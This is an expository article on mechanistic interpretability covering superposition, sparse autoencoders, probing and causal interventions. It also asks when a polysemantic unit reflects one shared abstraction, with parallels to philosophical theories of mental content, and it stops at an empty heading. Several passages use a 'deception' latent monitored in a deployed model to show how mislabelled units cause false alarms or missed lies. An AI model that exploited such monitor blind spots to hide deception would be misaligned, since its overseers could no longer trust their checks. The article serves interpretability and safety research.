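# Telling Shared Abstractions from Incidental Feature Sharing in Neural Networks

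## Neurons, directions and dictionary features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of the work consists of finding components that become active on certain inputs and naming them. But one component often responds to several concepts. Sometimes these are instances of a single idea that the network uses. Sometimes they are unrelated, and training has led to them being represented by the same component. In other cases, the concepts do have something in common, but the component's name describes something else. The component's activity can look much the same in all three cases.

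### Activation vectors and the linear picture

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector h. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, h has 768 entries. A neuron is one entry of this vector, so its activity on a token is a single number.

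Neurons were the obvious first thing to label, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts which an observer judges unrelated. The term describes these responses without explaining them. One simple possible explanation is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two quantities, f₁ and f₂, that lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron carries one of them. After both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and both look polysemantic. The two directions still meet at a right angle, so projecting h onto each of them returns f₁ and f₂ exactly.

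Whether single coordinates deserve attention depends on where they are in the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates special there. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out individual coordinates, and a property may lie along any direction.

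Hence the usual picture. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", whether or not any single neuron carries it. Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ and, on a given token, a value fᵢ for how strongly it is present. The activation vector is their sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Most feature values are zero on most tokens. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, and some of their directions must then overlap. This is called superposition.

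This linear picture is an assumption with known exceptions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak one, in which only some are, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known counterexample, which is that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. In intervention experiments, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to do arithmetic with days and months. Engels and colleagues still treat h as a sum of a few features, but reject the idea that every feature is a line.

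In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later tested whether points on the circle between the days mean anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time to the sentence moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing h along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that there are seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is closer to one direction per day, though the seven states still share a plane and are in calendar order. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes another exception, in an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time.

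### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the directions wᵢ in a trained network beforehand, so they estimate them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network, on recorded activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the early applications of SAEs to language models.

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function):

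z = ReLU(W h + b)

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and there are usually many times more latents than entries in h. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction dᵢ per latent and rebuilds the vector by adding them up, along with a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

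loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The goal is to have few active latents, but their count has no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of their activations instead. The directions dᵢ usually have length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the activations sparser. Newer designs such as the Top-k SAE keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.

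As a toy example, suppose h = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), the constants b and c are zero, and the dictionary has four latents.

| Latent | Encoder row | Row times h | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |

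Latents 3 and 4 rebuild h exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could also rebuild h exactly, with activations 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5, but the loss would be 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.33. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors using latent 4 over latents 1 and 2.

Suppose, however, that the later layers use the first coordinate for one purpose and the second for another, and never use the direction of latent 4 as such. The two losses would still be 0.25 and 0.33, because the formula does not include the later layers or the network's output. The loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, whether or not the network uses the latents.

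*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a code for transmitting activations, so the length of a description can be measured in bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw entries at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits per token. An existing SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token, needs about 1,405 bits: for each active latent, 7 for its value and between 14 and 15 to identify it. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, since it loses 7% of the variance. An extremely sparse code can still be long. A dictionary with one entry for every possible input would need only one active latent per token, but identifying that latent would take 13,993 bits.

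In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents had clear meanings, including a well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues nonetheless call the loss only a proxy for what they care about.

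A good score on the standard tests does not certify that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is one of the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all belonging to the most frequent features. The fourth recovered 43%. Because these activations did not come from a trained network, Korznikov and colleagues also used real models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, against 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The mildest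 version is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it only keeps each direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start. That leaves a component of up to 0.6 free to point anywhere, which is a lot of freedom in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model they used.

One remedy is to include the model's output in the SAE's training loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) worried that ordinary SAEs may learn the structure of the dataset more than that of the network's computation. They fed the rebuilt vector through the rest of GPT-2 small and penalised any change in its predictions. For about the same damage to those predictions, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token and theirs needed 28. So a good part of what an ordinary dictionary describes has little effect on the model's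 predictions. The rebuilt vector may still produce the same output through computations that the original network does not use, and they added further terms to the loss to discourage this.

### Four ways to examine a unit

A neuron, a direction and a latent each yield one number per token, and "unit" here means any of the three. Researchers can either read that number or change it and see how the output changes.

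An example from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) illustrates both. A model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The word "senators" is the same in both sentences, so any difference in h at that word must come from the subject.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property chosen in advance. Here they would collect h from many such sentences and fit a direction a and a constant b so that a·h + b is positive when the subject is plural. Success would show that the subject's number can be read from h, but not that the model uses this information.

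Ablation removes a unit's activity, or replaces it with its average, to see what changes. If the model relies on the direction a for agreement, deleting the component of h along a should weaken the model's preference for "is" after "author" and "are" after "authors".

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding the plural direction while the model processes "The author near the senators" should make "are" more likely.

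A swap intervention replaces the value of a feature in one context by its value from another. The model processes the "authors" sentence, the researcher records the value along a, and the model then processes the "author" sentence with that value in place of its own. If a has length one, the altered vector is

h_new = h_author + (a·h_authors − a·h_author) a

and everything at right angles to a stays as it was. The value is one that the network itself produced, which is not true of an arbitrary steering push. The literature also uses the names interchange intervention and activation patching, as *pyvene* (2024), a paper on a software library for such experiments, notes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general definition, in which any set of internal variables takes the values it would have had on a different input.

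Arora and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on 29 grammatical tasks. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping along a probe's direction shifted the log odds towards the other sentence's continuation by 3.42 on average, at the best position in each layer, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. A direction found only by reading activations can therefore affect the output. Directions trained to flip the output produced a shift of 9.95, but the same training can make a model produce arbitrary pairings of input and output. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily better evidence of what the model does without intervention.

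### One thing or several

Suppose that a unit responds to A and to B. What would show that it represents one thing?

One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled "transit infrastructure". The passages that Templeton and colleagues print for it mention a railway bridge, an underwater tunnel, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, and an aqueduct. All of these fit the label, but they also fit "a crossing that traffic has to squeeze through", and two of the passages mention choke points. The network may also have separate features for bridges and for tunnels, which this dictionary, the smallest of the three, combines into one latent. More passages about bridges and tunnels would not distinguish between these explanations. A passage about a bus depot might help, because a latent for transit infrastructure should respond to it and a latent for crossings should not. A swap between a bridge context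 and a tunnel context might also help, if the network uses the same value in the same way for both.

Anyone who relies on a unit's label assumes that it holds on inputs nobody has checked. Suppose engineers monitor a "deception" latent in a deployed model and raise an alarm when it becomes active. If the latent mixes deception with something unrelated, they will get false alarms, and suppressing it will damage the unrelated thing too. If it tracks the vocabulary of lying rather than the act, they will miss lies told in ordinary words. The usual evidence for labels doesn't rule out either problem. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that automatically written labels are scored on how well they predict when a latent is active on new text, which leaves the latent's causal role open. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability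 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable experiments, but an engineer who takes "this latent encodes deception" at face value runs the same risks in either case.

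## What would make a shared response one abstraction

Labeling a latent "transit infrastructure" implies both that bridges and tunnels have something in common that activates the latent and that the model makes some use of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes both in its description of a feature as a correspondence between part of the model and an external condition "that the model leverages in carrying out some task".

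A unit that responds to several concepts represents a shared abstraction if the concepts share content, a cause and a use, and if what someone learns about one transfers to the others.

### The four conditions

Inputs have common content if a rule determines which ones belong and still works on instances that nobody used to find it. For example, the rule "a crossing that traffic has to squeeze through" covers bridges and tunnels, but also mountain passes. A list such as "a bridge or a tunnel" would need a new item each time the latent responded to something new.

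A rule can pass a test on new examples and still be wrong. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B for latents that track a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where 1 would be perfect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tracks something like "the letter near the start", which is a real common property but not the one on the label. Only 5% of the latents they selected closely matched their letter.

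Common cause means that the instances reach the unit through a shared computation. For example, earlier layers might detect from either a bridge or a tunnel that vehicles must pass through a narrow place, and send that result to the unit. There is no common cause if the unit just adds up the outputs of unrelated bridge and tunnel detectors. This condition is not strictly required, because every abstraction has to be assembled somewhere. A unit can represent days of the week even if its input comes from seven separate detectors, one per name. When the routes are separate, the evidence for one abstraction has to come from what happens after the unit.

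Common use means that later layers treat the instances alike. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper or John the Evangelist. The use is identical, but the two share little besides the name, and an automatically written description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The John neuron presumably isn't among them, because it adds the same word both times. The low figure is therefore compatible with many neurons responding to unrelated inputs.

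Transfer means that what someone learns about one instance carries over to the others. If a probe trained only on bridges also picks out tunnels, that is evidence for a common representation. But a probe can also transfer by relying on a shortcut. A probe trained on lies in passages that contain the word "lie" will work on other passages that contain it, so the new contexts have to lack the shortcut (a later section covers how researchers measure this).

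People disagree about which conditions are essential. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for calling a unit "monosemantic", and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another. It says only two of them define the term: the unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. It treats the other three (coherent inputs, reliable detection of a concept and a short description) as either inconclusive evidence or a convenience for human readers.

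That test depends almost entirely on how the network uses the response. It works for someone who wants to know what the network computes, and the John neuron would probably pass, with "the next word is John" as its variable. It works less well for an engineer with an alarm, who reads the label as a statement about the input and so needs the content to be right too.

### Four explanations of a shared response

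In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons drive individual neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later neurons use their output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes by the computation each activation took part in. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

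A neuron might respond to both "Colorado" and "tornado" for any of four reasons, and its activations on those two words would be the same in each case. Both words end in "ado", and a common response caused by a real but shallow property like this is surface sharing. Colorado also gets many tornadoes, so texts often mention them together, and a common response to distinct things that often occur together is associative sharing. The neuron might instead represent something like "the weather-beaten western plains", which would be a shared abstraction, and it should then also respond to Kansas and hailstorms. Finally, two features might happen to use the same neuron without the network exploiting any common property, which is incidental sharing.

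Shared responses that come only from surface features, such as spelling, are common enough to distort measurements. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular written word with several senses. Of these neurons, 67.3% were sense-blind, meaning they responded largely independently of the word's sense, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A probe trained on the activity of the sense-blind neurons could identify the written word 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, close to chance. A probe on randomly chosen neurons identified the sense 69% of the time. An observer who looks at the meanings would call a sense-blind neuron polysemantic, although it responds to one thing, the spelling.

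Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the Qwen study, gives examples of associative sharing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When a neuron for the Titanic is only weakly active, the text may be about voyages in general, or steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A unit that responded to both lying and disapproval of lying, which often occur in the same passage, would be more awkward for a monitor because it could be active when the model is condemning a lie rather than telling one.

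The standard example of incidental sharing is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions image neurons that respond to "poetry" and "dice". Even these two could share a surface property, since a page of verse and a die both have small dark marks on a pale background. If that property explained the response, the neurons should also respond to dominoes and sheet music.

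| Explanation | Content | Cause | Use | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abstraction | One rule, which extends to new kinds of input | Usually shared | The same for all instances | To all instances |
| Incidental sharing | No rule beyond the list | Separate | Different, if other units supply the context | None expected |
| Surface sharing | One rule, about the shallow property | Shared, through that property | The same, as far as that property matters | Wherever that property is present |
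| Associative sharing | Two rules | Separate, or one by way of the other | Partly the same | As far as the two things occur together |

Real units can fit more than one row. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and later detected "do it yourself". Spelling connects "iy" to "diy", and meaning connects "diy" to "do it yourself", but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy" and has nothing else obvious in common with it. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of what looks like arbitrary packing. Each step has a reason, but those reasons don't add up to one rule for all three responses, so relying on a single label for the neuron is still a problem.

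### Horses, emeralds and jade

All of this assumes that people can tell related things from unrelated ones. Any two things share some property (poems and dice are both smaller than the moon), so "unrelated" has to mean "without a common property that matters", by some standard. Part of that standard is the level of detail. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Tigges and colleagues accept that what counts as a single concept is partly a choice, so they classify neurons by computational role first and by the similarity of the texts second.

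Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Suppose a symbol occurs in someone's mind when they see a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. The natural reading is that the symbol means "horse" and the second case is a mistake, but it might equally mean "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case neither is a mistake. Jerry Fodor gave this disjunction problem its best-known form in 1984, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. The same problem arises when a "deception" latent activates on sarcasm, which could be a false alarm or a correct response to "deception or sarcasm".

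The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews the main answers and reports that none is generally accepted. One answer counts only what causes the symbol under normal conditions, such as good light, in which nobody mistakes a cow for a horse. The objection is that the symbol might then mean "horse in good light", and that nothing explains why it should still mean "horse" in the dark. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they name a unit after its strongest activations and treat the weak ones as noise. Tigges and colleagues offer some justification for this, because neurons in their model had most of their effect through the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations. But a monitor has to work on inputs unlike those used to name the unit, so the abnormal conditions are the important ones for it.

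Another answer is based on function. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that respond to dogs and make them freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so natural selection gives the neurons the function of registering dogs. Fodor objected that sensitivity to anything that looks like a dog would have helped the rabbits just as much. In other versions, the function comes from what an individual learned, but a cow on a dark night would have set off the symbol during learning too.

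Training resembles both selection and learning, and has the same gap. If lies and the vocabulary of lying nearly always occurred together in the training text, a unit for either would have lowered the loss by about the same amount. Theories based on history also have the odd implication that "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person created by accident, would have states without content because he has no past. A network that got the same weights by accident would behave exactly like the trained one, and an engineer would have no reason to monitor it differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* keeps the more useful half of the idea, which is to look at the function a representation serves in the larger system. Researchers can examine that function in a finished network, and it amounts to the condition of common use.

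Fodor's answer was asymmetric dependence. Cows set off the "horse" symbol only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would too, but horses would still set it off even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. The dependence has to hold now, not just in the past. Otherwise Pavlov's dogs would wrongly meet the condition, since they salivate at the bell only because they once salivated at food. Similarly, the "diy" neuron's response to the phrase grew out of its response to the letters, but that doesn't show whether the first response still depends on the second.

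Critics object that electrodes could activate the symbol for horses without horses playing any part. Steering can activate a unit in a network in the same way, so the test has to be limited to ordinary inputs. Researchers could then run it as an experiment, at least in principle, by changing the network so that one group of inputs no longer activates the unit and checking whether the other group still does.

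Jade is a hard case for Fodor's theory. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from setting off a "jade" symbol would then have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory gives the symbol no meaning, not even jade. In a network unit, mutual dependence between the responses to two groups of inputs suggests that both groups reach the unit through some common property, although it may be as shallow as the look of a green stone. One-way dependence suggests a mistake or an association. If each response survives the loss of the other, incidental sharing becomes more likely.

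In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to make a different point, which bears on transfer. If many samples support a general claim about jade, but all of them turn out to be jadeite, then we have evidence for a claim about jadeite and very little evidence about nephrite. Similarly, testing a deception probe on a thousand examples of one kind of lie gives a researcher very little evidence about how it will perform on other kinds.

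More examples don't remove the difficulty either, as Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the rest will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. Similarly, a "deception" latent might track deception in the kinds of text researchers have tested and something else in other text.

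Goodman argued that whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it artificial. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the two colours swapped, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have a long record of using it to make predictions.

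A network need not have the same entrenched vocabulary as its observers. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* has a small example, in which a network with a single layer of neurons has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. Some of the neurons therefore respond to x + y. A researcher who varies one input at a time finds that such a neuron is active when either x or y is large, and may record two concepts. But someone who started from the sum s and the difference d would regard x as the mixture, since x = (s + d)/2. The two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, but the sum and difference better describe the network's computation, because it squares them and never squares x or y alone. The quantities that a network's later steps operate on are thus its counterpart to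 entrenchment.

### Abstractions that nobody has named

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says of the neuron for cats and cars that "as far as anyone can tell" it is not responding to an underlying feature that they share. The wording is careful. Without the caution, the argument goes like this:

1. A unit responds to cats and to cars.
2. People have studied the examples and found no relevant property that cats and cars share.
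3. If there were such a property, and the network used it, those people would have found it.
4. So the network uses no such property, and the sharing is incidental.

The third step is the doubtful one. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. It goes up both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic. In their survey, Barez and colleagues likewise allow that a machine-specific concept may have no natural human description and still be a coherent, reusable piece of information. They add that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people readily understand, which makes it less surprising that researchers fail to find the other sort.

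A bolder form of the objection is that "polysemanticity" is a misnomer. English speakers use the word "gate" for both the one in a garden fence and the one across a driveway. People whose language had a separate word for each might think that English speakers had packed two concepts into one word, although "gate" has a single core meaning. Most neurons may likewise represent one simple idea, which the network combines with others to express the concepts people have words for. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position by defining a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a latent always form a concept, and whether the latent is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary.

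Under that definition, however, every latent represents a concept. Even a unit with cats and cars packed into it at random would represent the set of all cats and cars. The claim that "there may be a concept here that nobody has named" is also compatible with any responses. It becomes a testable hypothesis when it predicts responses that nobody has looked at yet.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a way to score such predictions. Let z be a new passage, y(z) the unit's observed response to it, pₑ(z) the response that an account e predicts, and p₀(z) an uninformed guess. With a scoring rule s that gives higher marks to better predictions, the account's lift is

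P(e) = average of s(pₑ(z), y(z)) − average of s(p₀(z), y(z))

Suppose that half of 200 new passages activate the unit. Guessing gets 100 right, and an account that gets 170 right has a lift of 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. The list "cats or cars" would also have a positive lift if the new passages were about cats, cars or neither, so the researcher needs new kinds of input to tell a rule from a list. In the thermodynamic example, "warming or mixing" predicts no activation when ice melts at a constant temperature, or when a gas expands into a vacuum without getting warmer. Entropy rises in both cases, so a direction that represents entropy should respond to both. The researcher's account doesn't have to name entropy. A classifier fitted to the warming and mixing cases would be enough if it also picked out the melting ice.

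Existing tests of neuron descriptions only partly show whether a neuron responds to a single abstraction. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. A neuron that tracks the vocabulary of lying would pass this test with the label "deception", because most random text contains neither deception nor that vocabulary. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it can't show what else activates it.

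Requiring a short rule excludes a lot of overlaps. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of SAE latents and looked for rules that described the tokens on which both were active. They found a good rule for 31% of these sets, compared with 1 to 4% of the sets of tokens that activated only one latent of the pair. Some of the rules described groups that have no everyday name. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of sorting were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete", which a programmer would recognise as list operations. Zhang and colleagues could find no meaning in other overlaps, even where the two latents were often active together.

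## How unrelated features come to share a unit

When two unrelated features share a unit, later layers have the extra work of telling them apart. The usual explanation for this sharing is that a network has more useful features than dimensions, and that sharing does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Others had speculated about this idea, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its standard form and demonstrated it in small networks whose features were known because they had been chosen in advance.

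### The toy model

Each input is a list of n feature values. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The model uses the direction wᵢ both to write feature i into h and to read it back out. Training adjusts the directions and the constants bᵢ to reduce the squared error (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², weighted by an importance that the researchers set for each feature. An SAE does the reverse, mapping the m numbers to a long list.

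In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions. With dense inputs, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a model with m dimensions does best by representing only the m most important features, however sparse the inputs are.

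To see why the ReLU matters, write out what the readout for feature i receives:

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j

The sum is the interference, the error that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Suppose feature i is absent and only one other feature is active. If the overlap is negative, the readout receives a negative number, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. A negative bᵢ lets the ReLU output zero for small positive overlaps too, although it also lowers the reading when feature i is present. Large spaces also help keep interference small, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions m, even though only m directions can be exactly at right angles.

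### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that

h = f₁ − f₂

and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
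| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are right unless both features are active. Then the features cancel, h is 0, and both readouts are 0 even though both features are present. With values other than 0 and 1, the features can cancel only partly. If f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.6 and the readouts are 0.6 and 0.

Each readout is off by 1 with probability p², so its mean squared error is p². Always guessing the feature's average would give an error of p(1 − p), which is the feature's variance. The share of the variance that the readout explains is therefore

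R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features grow rarer.

A linear readout has the form ah + b, and the best one explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Write v for p(1 − p). The covariance of f₁ and h is v, since f₂ is independent of f₁, and the variance of h is 2v, since both features contribute to it. So

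R² = v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2

whatever the value of p. Rarity doesn't help, because a straight line that raises the estimate of f₁ when h goes from 0 to 1 must lower it by as much when h goes from 0 to −1. But f₁ is absent when h is −1 and nearly always absent when h is 0, so the estimate should be about the same for both.

A poor linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from the activations. A probe that only classifies f₁ as present or absent does much better here. Its cutoff is a nonlinear step, so the rule "f₁ is present if h is above 0.5" fails only when both features are active.

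The network could instead store f₁ alone. If the readout for f₂ is then always zero, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Guessing the average of f₂ instead of zero slightly reduces the error of storing f₁ alone, and sharing is then better only when p is below one third. This calculation doesn't depend on what the features mean. If f₁ is "cat" and f₂ is "car", h is a clear case of incidental sharing, which occurs because pictures containing both cats and cars are rare enough.

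Some different inputs produce the same h, so no decoder, however complicated, can tell them apart. Three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the ReLU readout is then exact whenever only one of them is active. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so h is the same as when none is active.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

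Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. For the pair in one dimension, the numerator is 1 and the sum is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Three features at 120 degrees each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the five in the pentagon each have 2/5. In all these arrangements the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and they cannot add up to more.

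Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality. When they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 instead of spreading out evenly, and antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. They suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to the toy model. Besides causing reconstruction error, packing made the models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small input changes designed to cause a large error. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

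Total capacity is limited, so giving more to one feature leaves less for the others. Scherlis and colleagues consider how much a small increase in a feature's capacity would reduce the loss. At the best allocation, this marginal value is the same for all features that share dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above this common value at a capacity of 1. The network drops a feature if its marginal value is below the common value even at a capacity of 0. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity reduces the loss more than the one before, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and the rest nothing.

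They solved this exactly for a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. What matters besides importance is the kurtosis k, the average of fᵢ⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

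Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m.

For example, features that are zero ten times out of eleven and otherwise ±√11 have k = 11. If importance is measured in units that make λ equal to 1, a feature with an importance of 0.6 gets 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a dimension. Features with an importance above 1 get a full dimension each, and those below 0.2 get none. If k is 3 or less, features don't share dimensions, and the m most important features get one each. For on-or-off features like these, k is 3 or less when they are active at least a third of the time.

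So features share dimensions when they are rare and moderately important. The exact thresholds are specific to this model, but Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a model with two features and one dimension when they varied the second feature's importance. The changes between outcomes were abrupt.

### Features that occur together

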